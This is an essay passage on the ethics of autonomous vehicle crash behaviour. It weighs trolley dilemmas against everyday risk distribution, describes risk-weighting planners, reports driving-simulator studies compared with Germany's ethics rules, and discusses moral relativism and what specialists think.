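A reference driver that only brakes cannot choose between hitting a child and hitting an adult, and the legal phrase does not help much either. Driving instructors can describe how a careful person passes parked cars, but they have no established practice for deciding whom to hit. A court might accept that a motorist who swerved and one who stayed in lane had both acted as a competent and careful driver could in an emergency, in which case the standard would permit either choice.

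The government could defend this by pointing out that it judges human drivers the same way, without requiring them to know the right answer in advance. The defence is weaker for a manufacturer, which can decide at leisure and will apply its decision to every car it sells. Principle 6 does impose a limit, because a company whose cars regularly protected passengers by swerving towards pedestrians could be creating a disproportionate risk for one group. But it would take many crashes to detect such a pattern from casualty figures, and until then the regulator would have to ask the company what its software was designed to do.

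## Whether to govern crash dilemmas or everyday risk

The German commission wrote rules for crashes in which a car cannot avoid hitting somebody, while the British draft has none. Whether that is a serious gap depends on how much such crashes matter. Many engineers and some philosophers would rather govern the ordinary choices of speed, distance and timing, which affect how often people get hurt and who gets hurt.

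### The case against dilemmas

David Twohig, who used to work for Waymo, calls the trolley problem a myth. Caradisiac's *Les voitures autonomes ne choisiront jamais qui doit vivre et mourir* (2026) reports his argument that, in theory, a self-driving car could never face an accident it cannot prevent.

A company could make this nearly true by having its cars drive very slowly. To be sure of stopping for a child who steps out 3 metres ahead, a car with the same brakes as in the earlier examples would have to pass every row of parked cars at about 14 kilometres per hour or less. Waymo's car in Santa Monica was travelling at 27 kilometres per hour when it began to brake for the child it hit. Companies accept some risk of such collisions in exchange for faster journeys, and somebody has to decide how much risk to accept.

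Another common argument is that dilemmas are too rare to matter. Freewheeling's *Why Doesn't the AV Industry Care About the "Trolley Problem"?* cites an estimate that people drive 12 trillion miles a year worldwide. At that mileage, even one dilemma every 12 billion miles would mean about 1,000 a year.

The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich objects to trolley cases on grounds other than rarity. He argues that their assumptions fit together badly, because the crash has to be unavoidable, yet the car must have enough control to choose whom to hit. A car with that much control could often avoid the crash. Both assumptions can hold at once, for example when a car has room to turn but not to stop, but requiring both narrows the range of real cases. Himmelreich also thinks that trolley cases are better suited to cars that follow explicit rules written by engineers than to cars that learn from data.

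Himmelreich also objects that the outcomes in a trolley case are certain, whereas a real car may misjudge what it sees, and the pedestrian may jump back. *Steps Towards Real-world Ethics for Self-driving Cars* (Holstein, Dodig-Crnkovic and Pelliccione, 2021) makes the same point, and adds that a manufacturer's decision to fit cheaper sensors is an ethical choice missing from the trolley debate. Himmelreich's political objection is that a trolley case is about what one person should do, but people who disagree about morality have to share the same roads and need a political answer.

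Himmelreich calls extreme situations "a distraction" and would rather study pedestrian crossings and left turns. A car approaching a crossing must estimate whether the person at the kerb is about to step out. If it slows for everyone who might, its passengers and the traffic behind lose time. If it slows only for people who are almost certain to step out, it will sometimes brake too late. Cars make this decision far more often than they face dilemmas, so a small change in the rule can affect many people.

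Julian De Freitas and colleagues similarly argue in *From driverless dilemmas to more practical commonsense tests for automated vehicles* (2021) that dilemmas are of limited use to engineers and lawyers. They propose using more realistic situations to test a car's common sense as part of an extended driving test.

### Should the car simply brake?

Some critics of dilemmas think physics usually settles them. A tyre has limited grip for both braking and turning, so a car that swerves loses less speed before it hits something. The philosopher Rebecca Davnall concludes that braking in a straight line is always the least risky response to a trolley dilemma. Geisslinger, Poszler and colleagues (2021), in *Autonomous Driving Ethics*, reply that this fails if the possible victims are at different distances. A car that would hit a child 8 metres ahead may be able to swerve and stop before it reaches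 an adult 15 metres away.

Hölzer (2025), in *Enter Technico*, defends braking as the default because present systems cannot reliably recognise a person's age or always count the people in front of them. Leaving the road also adds dangers, such as loose surfaces, hidden obstacles and rolling over. UN Regulation 157 already allows a lane-keeping system to swerve only if this is at least as safe as braking and does not cause a collision with another road user in its path. Hölzer works on the ethics of automated driving for Mercedes-Benz, though he wrote the article as a doctoral researcher.

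These are good reasons to brake when the car cannot reliably identify what is beside it. They weaken as sensors improve, and Hölzer recommends this rule only until cars can manage the uncertainty. A car that can reliably detect five children ahead and one adult on the pavement has most of the information a trolley case supplies. Requiring it to brake in its lane may still be right, but that rule needs a moral defence as well as a technical one.

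### Dilemmas as tests of principle

Geoff Keeling, the critic of imitation, defends trolley cases in *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles* (2020). He argues that they isolate one moral consideration at a time, so that people can work out which principles should govern harm before adding the complications of real traffic. In his view, this makes the cases valuable whether or not they will happen. In a 2025 book that Hölzer reviews, Norbert Paulo and Lando Kirchmair similarly describe such cases as a "laboratory of the mind".

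Hölzer objects that trolley cases, which leave out uncertainty, cannot show how much a 10 per cent chance of death should count, or how to weigh a broken leg against a small risk of dying. This is true, but it shows only that trolley cases are not enough. Researchers who want cars to distribute risk fairly have also used artificial cases to find faults in their own principles.

For example, Geisslinger and colleagues consider a principle that people's risks should be as equal as possible. They imagine a car that can either kill two people with certainty or leave one safe and give the other a 1 per cent chance of a trivial injury. The principle favours killing both, because their risks are then equal. A car is unlikely to face this choice, but the example shows that nobody should program equality as the only goal.

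### Small choices, repeated across a fleet

Jean-François Bonnefon, Azim Shariff and Iyad Rahwan connected crash dilemmas with ordinary driving in a 2019 article. Geisslinger and colleagues take up their example of a self-driving car between a cyclist and a lorry. Moving away from the lorry makes the passenger safer but puts the cyclist in more danger, and moving away from the cyclist does the opposite. On most journeys nobody is hurt, and nobody has chosen a victim, but over millions of journeys the car's usual position affects how many of the dead are cyclists and how many are passengers.

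This is a statistical version of the trolley problem, and it avoids most of Himmelreich's objections. It does not require an unavoidable crash or certain outcomes, and it arises both for cars that learn from data and for those that follow written rules. Bull bars, metal frames on the front of a vehicle, are a precedent. Drivers do not fit them to kill a particular pedestrian, but studies found that they increased the danger to people outside the vehicle, and the European Union banned them.

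Google described in a 2014 patent how a car could choose its position in the lane to reduce its own exposure to risk. If a car hit a cyclist, it would be very hard to tell from that one collision that the car had been 20 centimetres too close in order to protect its passenger. Regulators would have to look for the pattern in a whole fleet's driving.

### Risk as probability times harm

To compare such choices, engineers need to measure risk. Geisslinger and colleagues define it as:

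R = p × H

Here p is the probability of a collision and H is the harm it would do to a particular person, on a scale from 0 to 1. Both depend on the path the car takes. A 2 per cent chance of a collision with a harm of 0.5 gives a risk of 0.01, the same as a 1 per cent chance of the worst possible harm.

The probability also includes the risk to people the car cannot see. A path close to parked cars carries a slightly higher risk because somebody may be hidden behind them, which can be a reason to slow down before a child appears.

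In *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022) built these ideas into a working planner. It estimates harm from the masses and speeds of those involved, the angle and area of impact, and whether a person is inside a vehicle. They fitted the estimates to American crash data and left out age, sex and other personal characteristics.

Mass matters because the lighter party's speed changes more in a collision. Suppose an 1,800-kilogram car hits the back of a bicycle that weighs 90 kilograms with its rider, and the car is travelling 30 kilometres per hour faster. The paper's formula implies that the cyclist's speed changes by about 28.6 kilometres per hour and the car's by about 1.4. A planner that considered only its passenger's risk would have little reason to avoid this collision.

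### What the planner weighs

The planner generates many possible paths and calculates each person's risk on each one. It rejects every path that exceeds a maximum acceptable risk and scores the rest for risk, comfort and progress. It follows the best path for a moment, then starts again. If every path exceeds the maximum, it considers only risk.

The maximum acceptable risk cannot be zero, or the car would often be unable to move, which engineers call the freezing robot problem. Geisslinger and colleagues want society to debate how much risk it will accept in exchange for mobility. Societies already make this choice indirectly when they set speed limits.

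The risk score combines four principles:

J = w₁ × total risk + w₂ × inequality + w₃ × worst harm − w₁ × responsibility

The first term is the average risk per person, which a utilitarian would minimise. The second is the average difference between people's risks. The third is the greatest harm anybody could suffer, however unlikely, and reflects Rawls's concern for the worst-off. The last term reduces the weight given to people responsible for the danger. The w's are weights.

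Each principle is included partly to correct the others. Minimising total risk can leave one person with far more risk than everyone else, and equality alone can make two deaths preferable to a scratch. The worst-harm principle, absurdly, would require a car to take a path certain to do 99 per cent of the maximum harm to everyone in a crowd rather than one with a 1 per cent chance of doing the maximum harm to one person.

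Responsibility is the most troubling of the four when a child steps out from behind parked cars. The planner works out where each road user could legally go and treats someone outside that area as partly responsible for a collision, so the child's risk would count for less than that of the adult on the pavement. People in motor vehicles also carry a little responsibility wherever they are, because their vehicles create most of the danger. Geisslinger and colleagues admit that software cannot tell a careless pedestrian from one who is running for their life. Most people would also not hold a four-year-old responsible, but a planner that ignores age cannot make this exception.

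### An overtaking example

Suppose a self-driving car is overtaking a cyclist on a fast country road while a lorry approaches. It can pass close to the cyclist or swing wide, nearer the lorry. The figures below are invented and cover a billion such overtakings. For simplicity, H is the chance that a collision kills the person, and the lorry driver is never hurt.

| | Close pass | Wide pass | Better path |
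|---|---|---|---|
| Cyclist's risk | 10 collisions × 0.8 = 8 deaths | 5 collisions × 0.8 = 4 deaths | Wide |
| Passenger's risk | 0 deaths | 12 collisions × 0.5 = 6 deaths | Close |
| Total | 8 | 10 | Close |
| Difference between the two | 8 | 2 | Wide |

A planner that minimises total risk passes close to the cyclist, because this saves two lives, while one that equalises risk swings wide. The worst-harm term makes no difference, since hitting the cyclist is the worst possible outcome on either path.

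If we leave out responsibility, the combined score depends on the weights. The average risk is 4 for the close pass and 5 for the wide one, so the scores are 4w₁ + 8w₂ and 5w₁ + 2w₂. With equal weights, the car swings wide. It passes close only if the weight of total risk (w₁) is more than six times the weight of equality (w₂).

The maximum acceptable risk can determine what the car does before the weights are applied. If nobody's risk may exceed 5 in a billion, the car has to wait behind the cyclist. A limit of 7 permits only the wide pass, and a limit of 10 permits both.

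### Leben's alternative

The philosopher Derek Leben proposed a simpler procedure in *A Rawlsian algorithm for autonomous vehicles* (2017). Like Rawls, Leben assumes that self-interested people who did not know their own position would choose the option whose worst result is best, a rule known as maximin. The car estimates each person's probability of survival under every available action, then picks the action whose lowest probability is highest.

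In the overtaking example, the person in most danger has a risk of 8 in a billion if the car passes close and 6 in a billion if it swings wide, so under Leben's algorithm the car swings wide. The algorithm needs no weights, which makes it easier to explain and harder for a manufacturer to adjust in its own favour.

However, the algorithm can ignore how many people are in danger. Suppose five children in the road would each have a 60 per cent chance of surviving if the car stayed in lane, while an adult on the pavement would have a 50 per cent chance if it swerved. The algorithm keeps the car in lane because 60 is more than 50. On average, staying in lane would kill two people, while swerving would kill 0.5.

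Keeling rejects Leben's proposal in *Against Leben's Rawlsian Collision Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (2017), and Geisslinger and colleagues accept his objection that maximin gives too much weight to the worst-off person's claim. Considering only survival also ignores non-fatal injuries. Their planner includes these, which means somebody has to choose its weights.

### Results in simulation

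Geisslinger and colleagues tested their ethical planner in 2,000 simulated scenarios set in towns, in the countryside and on motorways in the United States, Europe and China. Some scenarios came from recordings of real traffic, and the researchers designed others to be dangerous. They gave all the ethical planner's principles equal weight and compared it with a selfish planner, which minimised only the car's own risk, and a standard planner, which did not consider risk.

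Most risks were close to zero with every planner, so the researchers compared the 100 highest for each group of road users. Both planners that accounted for risk reduced it for everyone. The ethical planner exposed its own car to about as much risk as the selfish one but exposed other people to considerably less, especially pedestrians and cyclists.

The simulated accidents support this only in part. Pedestrians and cyclists suffered about as much total harm with the ethical planner as with the selfish one. Geisslinger and colleagues attribute this to errors in the risk model and the small number of accidents. They may be right, but the benefit to pedestrians and cyclists still appears mainly in the planner's own risk estimates. The researchers also left the responsibility principle out of the test, because the other road users followed fixed paths regardless of what the car did.

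*Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, from February 2026, identifies another weakness in the earlier planner, which assesses everybody's risk from the car's point of view. A car may calculate that it can safely cut in ahead of another vehicle, but if it comes out of the other driver's blind spot, that driver does not know what it will do. The paper's new planner therefore also estimates how predictable the car's movements are to others.

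Its designers simulated 683 scenes at T-junctions, merges and on a motorway, comparing a car that counted only its own risk with one that counted only other people's and one that counted both. Compared with the first car, the one that counted both faced 7.5 to 8.7 per cent more risk itself and reduced the risk to each other road user by 8.4 to 22.3 per cent. The figures varied with other road users' uncertainty about the car's movements, which the researchers set by hand. The car merged into a narrow gap when others could predict its movements well, but otherwise slowed down and waited for a larger one.

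The purely altruistic car did worst overall. It took on a lot of risk, but it didn't consistently make others much safer than they were with the car that counted both its own risk and theirs. This is evidence against assuming that the most self-sacrificing car is the most ethical. But the car that counts both adds up the risks with no term for equality or the worst-off, so it could still choose the close pass in the overtaking example.

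### Which proposals gain

If everyday risk is the main subject, virtue ethics looks much better than it did for crashes. A driver needs anticipation and consideration when passing a cyclist or merging in Bucharest, and experienced drivers have practised both. The "careful and competent driver" standard looks better for the same reason. It matters less that Britain has not said how to choose between victims, and its principle that no group should face a disproportionate increase in risk becomes one of the most important in the draft.

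Ethics committees would still have a role if regulation focused on everyday risk rather than crash dilemmas. Germany's rules against ranking victims would rarely apply, but its commission also required self-driving cars to cause less harm than human drivers, and the European experts treated dilemmas as an extreme case of risk management. Neither body specified how to divide the remaining risk between cyclists and passengers, so a committee would still have that to decide.

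Governing everyday risk instead of crash dilemmas would most weaken the proposals that depend on data about dilemmas. Neither the virtual-reality experiments nor the Moral Machine measured how much extra risk a passenger should accept to give a cyclist more room. Recordings of ordinary driving contain such choices, but the drivers made them with their own safety at stake. The public could still vote on questions about risk, but would need more help to understand them.

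An ethical knob for owners is also harder to defend if it controls everyday risk, because it could then endanger a cyclist on every journey instead of affecting people only in rare dilemmas. In the 2,000 scenarios, the selfish planner gave its own car little or no more advantage than the ethical planner did. This supports Gogoll and Müller's assumption that selfish settings harm others more than they help the owner.

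### Somebody still chooses the weights

Turning dilemmas into risks does not remove the moral disagreement. In the overtaking example, a utilitarian would give all the weight to total risk, and an egalitarian would give more weight to equality. Equal weights are not neutral, because total risk in the planner's formula is a probability multiplied by harm and is usually tiny, while worst harm ignores probability and can be close to 1. A slight difference in the worst possible harm can therefore outweigh a large proportional difference in total risk. Geisslinger and colleagues include an adjustment to reduce this effect, but someone has to choose its size too.

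They leave the final weights and the maximum acceptable risk to "a social consensus agreed upon by all road users", and suggest that countries or even individuals might choose differently. For a related model, Poszler (2024), in *Integrating ethical principles into AI systems*, lists value-laden terms that still need technical definitions. User studies could show what people prefer, but cyclists and passengers may well want different weights, and a survey cannot determine whose preference should prevail.

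An end-to-end system may have no explicit weights for a regulator to inspect. In that case, the regulator would have to set limits on outcomes, such as how closely the cars pass cyclists and how much risk they impose on people outside, and use records from the whole fleet to check that the cars stay within those limits.

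## Where committee rules and ordinary moral judgement conflict

A committee can write rules that most people would break if they were driving. Several researchers at Osnabrück University have measured how far the German rules depart from people's choices. Deciding what to do about a mismatch is harder. The public may reject cars that follow such rules, which is a reason to change the rules. But the rules may also exist to restrain the choices people make.

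### One driving experiment, two papers

Much of the evidence comes from one virtual-reality experiment, which two groups of researchers wrote up separately. Faulhaber, Dittmer and colleagues (2017) analysed how people drove (*Human decisions in moral dilemmas are largely described by Utilitarianism*). Bergmann and colleagues compared the same choices with moral theories and with the rules of Germany's Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving.

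The researchers tested 216 people, about two-thirds of them at the university and the rest at Osnabrück's city hall and a vehicle inspection centre. Fifteen stopped early because they felt sick or objected to the experiment, and twelve failed the training. The remaining 189 were aged 18 to 67, with an average age of 24, and two-thirds were men.

The set-up was much like that of Sütfeld and colleagues' first experiment, with four seconds to pick a lane and no way to brake. The car travelled at 36 kilometres per hour. When there was one adult in one lane and two, four or six in the other, participants hit the single adult 95.4 per cent of the time. The other scenes tested choices involving age, the pavement and the participant's own life.

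| Choice | What participants did |
|---|---|
| A child or an adult | 90% spared the child |
| A child or an elderly man | 91% spared the child |
| An adult or an elderly man | 72% spared the adult |
| A child or a kneeling adult | 79% spared the child |
| Two adults on the road or one on the pavement | 85% hit the one on the pavement |
| Three to seven adults on the road or one on the pavement | About 92% hit the one on the pavement |
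| Two adults or driving into a chasm | 52% chose the chasm |
| Four adults or driving into a chasm | 63% chose the chasm |
| Five to seven adults or driving into a chasm | About 70% chose the chasm |

### Age

The German rules forbid a car to distinguish between potential victims by age, yet nine in ten participants did so when one of the victims was a child. Faulhaber and colleagues included the kneeling adult, who was as tall as the child, to check whether participants were simply avoiding the smaller figure. Bergmann and colleagues add that his head was closer to the height of the car, which might make a fatal injury more likely. Participants spared him somewhat more often than a standing adult, but most still chose to save the child. Size and vulnerability therefore explain only part of the preference.

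The German commission's ban on discriminating by age clearly conflicts with how people behave. Bergmann and colleagues point out that the German constitution does not list age among the forms of discrimination it prohibits, so the commission could not simply have copied the ban from there.

### The pavement

Under the German rules, people who help create the risks of traffic must not sacrifice those who do not. Bergmann and colleagues read this as a clear ban on driving into someone on the pavement, even to save more lives. But 97.4 per cent of the participants in their study did so at least once.

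These figures make the conflict look more certain than it is, because a participant who hit one adult to save six could appeal to the commission's remark about several lives already in danger. The commission's members did not fully agree on that remark.

Faulhaber and colleagues also tested a choice between one child on the road and one adult on the pavement, and most participants spared the child. The numbers are equal here, so the commission's remark does not justify this choice, and the rules forbid preferring the child for being young. If the adult counts as uninvolved, the choice also breaks a second rule.

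However, the figures in the experiment just stood in the road, so participants could not tell whether they had been careless. Bergmann and colleagues acknowledge that it seems unfair for someone on the pavement to suffer for other people's inattention, and call for studies in which the people on the road are clearly reckless.

### Giving up one's own life

In the scenes with the chasm, 39 per cent of participants always sacrificed themselves, 20 per cent never did, and 17 per cent did so only once the group was large enough. The rest followed no consistent pattern. Bergmann and colleagues were surprised by how many chose self-sacrifice. They contrast this with the commission's position, which they interpret as forbidding cars that sacrifice their passengers.

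The commission objects only to imposing a duty on people to give up their lives for others, and a driver who volunteers is not under such a duty. The experiment shows that many people would sacrifice themselves, at least in a simulation. Researchers would have to show that people also approve of a manufacturer making that choice for its passengers to establish a conflict with the rule.

### Passengers, pedestrians and onlookers

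Kallioinen and colleagues, also from Osnabrück, came closer to this question by asking people to judge what a car did. In their first study, 184 people wearing headsets watched pairs of animations in which a car had to endanger one group or another. Participants chose the more acceptable outcome and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. Some saw a human driver and others a self-driving car. The researchers also placed each participant in the scene as a passenger, an observer or one of the pedestrians.

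Participants judged cars and human drivers by much the same standards. The researchers' statistical model estimated an 84 per cent chance of preferring to endanger people on the pavement rather than twice as many on the road, and a 71 per cent chance of preferring to endanger a group of adults rather than a smaller group that included children. But participants were not very sure about the children, with an average confidence of only 50. Observers were among the least confident, although people often consider an uninvolved observer the most objective judge.

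Participants' answers depended on how much danger the passengers faced. If the car could avoid two pedestrians by hitting a parked van, almost everyone wanted it to do so. If it had to drive towards a cliff edge instead, the chance that a participant preferred this fell to 53 per cent, and participants who sat in the car were less willing than pedestrians or observers. People seem happy for a car to shift some risk onto its passengers, but they are divided when the passengers would almost certainly die, which is where the commission's objection is strongest.

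In a second study, 368 people from 24 countries watched short animations online. When one pedestrian was ahead and another to the side, few participants wanted the car to swerve, but most did when more people were ahead. Participants were also somewhat less willing to let it swerve onto a pavement than onto another road. People think the pavement deserves protection, but most give that less weight than saving a second life.

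In another set of scenes, the car could save the pedestrians ahead only by swerving into a passing freight train, which endangered the car's one occupant. The table shows how many pedestrians had to be at risk before participants clearly favoured swerving.

| Participant's position | Self-driving car | Human driver |
|---|---|---|
| In the car | Two | Three |
| Observer | Two | Four |
| Pedestrian in the car's path | Two | One |

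Participants in different positions disagreed about what to expect of human drivers, with pedestrians expecting the most. They largely agreed that a self-driving car should protect its occupant against a single pedestrian but swerve to save two or more. This agreement is encouraging for anyone who has to write one rule for everybody. It also conflicts with the German rules more directly than the driving experiment does, because these participants approved of the car making a sacrifice on its occupant's behalf. But they were not choosing a car to buy, and earlier surveys found that people were much less willing to buy a car that would sacrifice them.

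People may agree on what a self-driving car should do and still judge it harshly for doing it. In the first of two experiments in *Humans, machines, and double standards* (Mayer, Buchner and Bell, 2023), 360 participants rated how morally justifiable it was for either a human driver or a self-driving car to kill the car's occupant or one, two or five pedestrians in a crash. They found actions more justifiable when more people survived, but they found every action less justifiable when the self-driving car had taken it. In the second experiment, naming the car Alina and describing it as if it had a mind reduced this difference but did not remove it. A manufacturer that followed public preferences exactly could therefore still face more criticism than a human driver would.

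### How firm are the findings?

Pucci and Gagliardi (2025), in *Moral dilemmas in virtual reality*, reviewed 29 papers, 26 of them with experimental results, and found that people in driving studies usually try to save the larger number and protect children. However, they list the papers by Faulhaber and Bergmann as separate studies with 189 participants each, although both describe the same people. Several of the other driving studies also come from Osnabrück. The findings about age and numbers are still fairly secure, because the Moral Machine found the same preferences among millions of respondents using a different method, but there is less evidence about pavements.

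The findings on self-sacrifice vary much more. In one experiment in the review, none of the 15 participants sacrificed themselves, while in another, most of the 60 did. Kallioinen and colleagues' results with the van and the cliff suggest that this is partly because people respond to how dangerous the alternative looks. Some of Faulhaber and colleagues' participants drove into the group because they thought a car travelling at 36 kilometres per hour would only injure people, whereas the chasm looked fatal. Such beliefs would make people seem more selfish than they are, while the lack of real danger in the experiments would make them seem braver.

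Time pressure also affects how drivers act. Pucci and Gagliardi describe a study in which 32 drivers had two seconds to react. Among those who had to hit either five pedestrians or one, only 43 per cent hit the one. Even among those who could have avoided the five by steering into an empty space, only 62.5 per cent did. Many of the drivers probably failed to steer in time, so their collisions are poor evidence of whether they valued saving the greater number.

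A more basic worry is that moral judgement may differ from moral action, as it did in the footbridge experiments. The difference seems smaller in traffic dilemmas. Kallioinen and colleagues' participants approved of much the same choices that drivers had made in the earlier experiment, and Sütfeld and colleagues found little difference between text and virtual reality. The driver's own life may be an exception. Kallioinen and colleagues cite an experiment by Luzuriaga and colleagues in which people who programmed a self-driving car were more willing to endanger its occupants than people driving in a simulator were. Everyday driving may also be different, since the ethicists surveyed by Cecchini and colleagues weighted character and rules quite differently depending on whether they read a story or watched a clip.

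Simulated action also differs from real action. Critics cited by Pucci and Gagliardi complain that participants in driving experiments control the car with a keyboard, hear a tone when it is time to decide and never learn why they are in the car. Faulhaber and colleagues also used arrow keys and beeps. Researchers could learn more about how people behave by making the simulation feel real, but some philosophers argue that this is wrong if it would be wrong to put a person through the same experience in reality.

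Participants might also have acted more nobly because they were taking part in a study. Bergmann and colleagues reduced this risk by telling participants, truthfully, that nobody could see their choices. Mayer (2022), in *Autonome Fahrzeuge und moralische Dilemmas* ("Autonomous Vehicles and Moral Dilemmas"), tested this directly and found no sign that a wish to look good explained people's readiness to sacrifice themselves for a larger group. A bigger limitation is that the participants were young people at a German university, who are not a good sample of the road users the rules are supposed to protect. Elderly pedestrians in particular might view the preference for the young differently.

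### Should the rules change?

Faulhaber and colleagues believe that programmers must take such strong tendencies into account, especially if they want society to accept the cars. This argument is serious because, if self-driving cars are safer than human drivers, rules that put people off using them could cause more deaths than they prevent.

Bergmann and colleagues want a reflective equilibrium, in which moral principles and particular judgements are adjusted to each other until they agree. They think the government should therefore explain the reasons for its rules, discuss them with the public, and reconsider them if people's attitudes still don't change significantly. Kallioinen and colleagues warn against basing laws on responses to simplified dilemmas at all.

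The case for keeping the rules is that they protect people from what others are inclined to do. German criminal law treats killing one person to save others as unlawful, even when a court excuses the driver. *Coping with Moral Dilemmas in German Criminal Law Theory and Justice* applies this to the driver of a full school bus who deliberately runs over a pedestrian on the pavement to save everyone on board. The law allows that a decent person might do this but still holds that the pedestrian had a right not to be killed, and a finding that 92 per cent of people would swerve does not refute that view.

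The commission noted that this excuse does not easily apply to engineers. The Technical University of Munich published an interview with Christoph Lütge, a business ethicist who sat on the commission, in *World's first ethical guidelines for automated driving*. One heading reads "Programmers should not decide who lives and who dies".

This defence is most convincing for the ban on using age. The rule protects elderly people, who would be hit most often if cars copied the participants. Bigman and Gray found majorities for ignoring age, which suggests that people's choices at the wheel are not their final view, although the result depended heavily on the wording.

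It is less convincing as a reason to let several people on the road die to protect one on the pavement. Experts often share the public's view of that case. *All things equal*, a 2025 interview study of specialists in self-driving cars, found that many wanted to save the greater number. One specialist was reluctant to sacrifice a single person for only a few others, because pedestrians have not accepted the risks that the cars' users have. The commission gave a similar reason for protecting uninvolved people, but it prohibited sacrificing them altogether, while this expert favoured a high threshold for the number of lives saved. A government could adopt such a threshold and still hold that bystanders have a special claim to protection.

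### What evidence on trust could settle

The argument for changing the rules depends on a prediction that people will trust or use the cars less if the cars follow rules most people would break. None of these experiments tested that prediction. They recorded which victim participants chose. Someone can disagree with a car's choice in a rare crash and still be glad to ride in it.

Researchers could test the prediction by describing the German rules to one group, describing the rules and the reasons for them to another, and telling a third that the car follows majority preferences. They could then ask people whether they would ride in the car and whether they would want it on their street. If the explanation removed most of the difference, the government could keep the rules but would need to explain them better. There is some reason to expect this, since support for the "careful and competent"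 standard nearly doubled in the British workshops after people had discussed it. Pucci and Gagliardi also describe an experiment in which people programming a car became more willing to risk its driver to save five pedestrians when they believed that others had done the same.

Evidence from actual use is so far indirect. Few of Waymo's many passengers can know what the car would do in a dilemma, which suggests that crash rules have little effect on demand while they remain unknown to the public. A widely reported death could change that. The most useful evidence would compare public reactions to a car that hit a child to protect someone on the pavement with reactions to a car that hit someone on the pavement to protect a child. Mayer and colleagues' results suggest that people would judge both cars more harshly than human drivers, so a fall in trust after the first crash would not by itself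 show that the rule had caused it.

Passenger numbers also leave out pedestrians, who share the street with driverless cars whether or not they trust them. Pedestrians' views are more likely to appear in complaints, local campaigns and city councils' decisions about where the cars may operate. Germany would be the natural place to collect this evidence, but it still has few driverless cars.

If trust did fall because of the ban on using age, a government would know how many passengers self-driving cars had lost as a result, and could estimate how many extra deaths result from people continuing to drive themselves. It would still have to decide whether preventing those deaths justifies letting cars steer towards the older person.

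## Whether there is a correct answer, and who may impose one

The German ban on distinguishing between victims by age could be right even though nine in ten drivers in the Osnabrück experiment spared a child rather than an adult, but only if a moral rule can be correct whatever people think of it. Even if the ban is correct, people who reject it can ask what entitles a government to impose it on them.

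### Can a rule for cars be true?

Moral realists think some moral claims are true whatever anyone believes. On this view, slavery was wrong even in societies that approved of it. Most realists are also universalists, who think one morality applies to everybody. Relativists think moral truth depends on the beliefs or traditions of a person or group, so the same act can be right in one society and wrong in another. Nihilists deny that there are any moral truths.

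Pölzler (2021) says in *The Relativistic Car* that almost everyone who writes about crashes involving self-driving cars has assumed universalism without arguing for it. He considers what would follow from a simple form of relativism, in which the moral beliefs of most people in a society determine what is right there. In his main example, taken from the Moral Machine, a car with failed brakes must kill either a boy crossing against the signal or an adult crossing on green. A universalist has to justify one choice without appealing to its popularity, and that justification would apply in every country, whereas a relativist could settle the question for each society by surveying which choice most people there believe is right.

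Pölzler gives two arguments for taking relativism seriously. Cultures disagree a great deal about morality, and he finds it implausible that whole cultures are badly mistaken, so perhaps each has its own moral truth. He also thinks a philosophical account of moral judgement should fit the way ordinary people understand it, and he cites experiments in which many ordinary people accepted that both sides of a moral disagreement could be right.

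The argument from disagreement is hard to apply to traffic, because people may disagree about facts rather than values. In a city where drivers ignore the signals, waiting for green does little to make crossing safer, so people there may blame a jaywalker less even if they agree with people elsewhere that careless people should bear more of the risk. Pölzler acknowledges that relativists have to rule out explanations like this. The experiments are not decisive either, since people can be wrong about whether a question has one correct answer.

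### A car that changes its ethics at the border

If relativism were true, a car driving from Russia into China should start giving less weight to sparing the boy, because the Moral Machine found a weaker preference for the young in the Eastern cluster. The beliefs of the car's owner and of people in the manufacturer's home country would not matter. The car would follow what local people believe, which may differ from how they drive.

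A programmer would still need to know whether "a society" means Bavaria, all of Germany, or the whole Western cluster, because that choice determines whether a car needs two settings for age or thousands of them. They would also need to know how large a majority must be, and whether people's first reactions count or only their considered beliefs.

Pölzler sees practical advantages in self-driving cars that act on local moral beliefs. People may accept them sooner, and a few manufacturing countries would not be exporting their morality to everyone else. These are good reasons to let countries choose, but they do not depend on relativism. A universalist who values self-government can also want each country to set its own rules, as it does for speed limits.

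Universalism and relativism give different answers when a majority wants something terrible. Under simple relativism, a car that steers towards an ethnic minority does the right thing if most people in that society approve. Pölzler prefers a qualified version from the philosopher David Wong, in which human nature and the human condition set limits that no society's beliefs can override. This rules out the racist car, but someone then has to work out where the limits are, which is much the same task that universalists already face. Pölzler does not recommend building the relativistic car. He thinks nobody can currently be sure whether morality is universal or relative.

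### Do specialists agree?

If there are correct answers, moral philosophers may be better than other people at finding them, since they have studied the arguments. But they disagree about dilemmas, and Savulescu and colleagues cite evidence that the wording of a question affects philosophers' intuitions as well as other people's. Philosophers seem to agree more about ordinary driving. In the survey by Pflanzer and colleagues, the theory they favoured made no detectable difference to their answers about it.

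The people who build and regulate the cars have a different kind of expertise. *All things equal* reports interviews with 46 of them, 24 in a Swiss group and 22 in an international one. Thirty-three had worked directly on self-driving cars, ten had more general experience of automation or traffic control, and three worked for regulators. In one of the study's two stories, a car comes round a blind bend and must hit one of two pedestrians. In the other, a boulder falls in front of the car, which can either hit it and kill the occupant or swerve onto the pavement and kill a pedestrian.

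| Reason for keeping or changing an answer | Specialists who gave it |
|---|---|
| Saving more lives | 17 |
| Obeying the rules of the road | 10 |
| Who was responsible or had accepted the risk | 10 |
| Whether the victim was a good or useful person | 5 |
| Protecting the car's occupant | 3 |

Some specialists gave several reasons, and others avoided the question. Eight insisted that the occupant should die rather than the pedestrian, no matter how the interviewer changed the story, because the occupant had chosen to travel by car. The three who put the occupant first were just as firm. So people who know the technology well can disagree completely about whom the car should kill. The numbers do not show which reason matters most to specialists in general, because the interviewers asked each person different follow-up questions.

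The specialists themselves claim little moral authority. Milford, Elger and Shaw (2024) interviewed 24 specialists in Switzerland for *Bearing the weight*, an earlier study from the same project. Twelve thought that engineers and programmers bore some moral responsibility for how the cars behave. Two said their own moral outlook would be a suitable guide for programming a car's behaviour in a crash, four were unsure and eight said it would not. One programmer would refuse to program such a choice without clear guidelines.

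Seventeen of the 24 wanted an ethical framework from outside, and 14 wanted many kinds of people to help write it. Eight mentioned ethicists or philosophers. This is good evidence that engineers would welcome guidance, at least in Switzerland. It gives little support to the view that engineers should decide because they know best.

### A naturalist proposal

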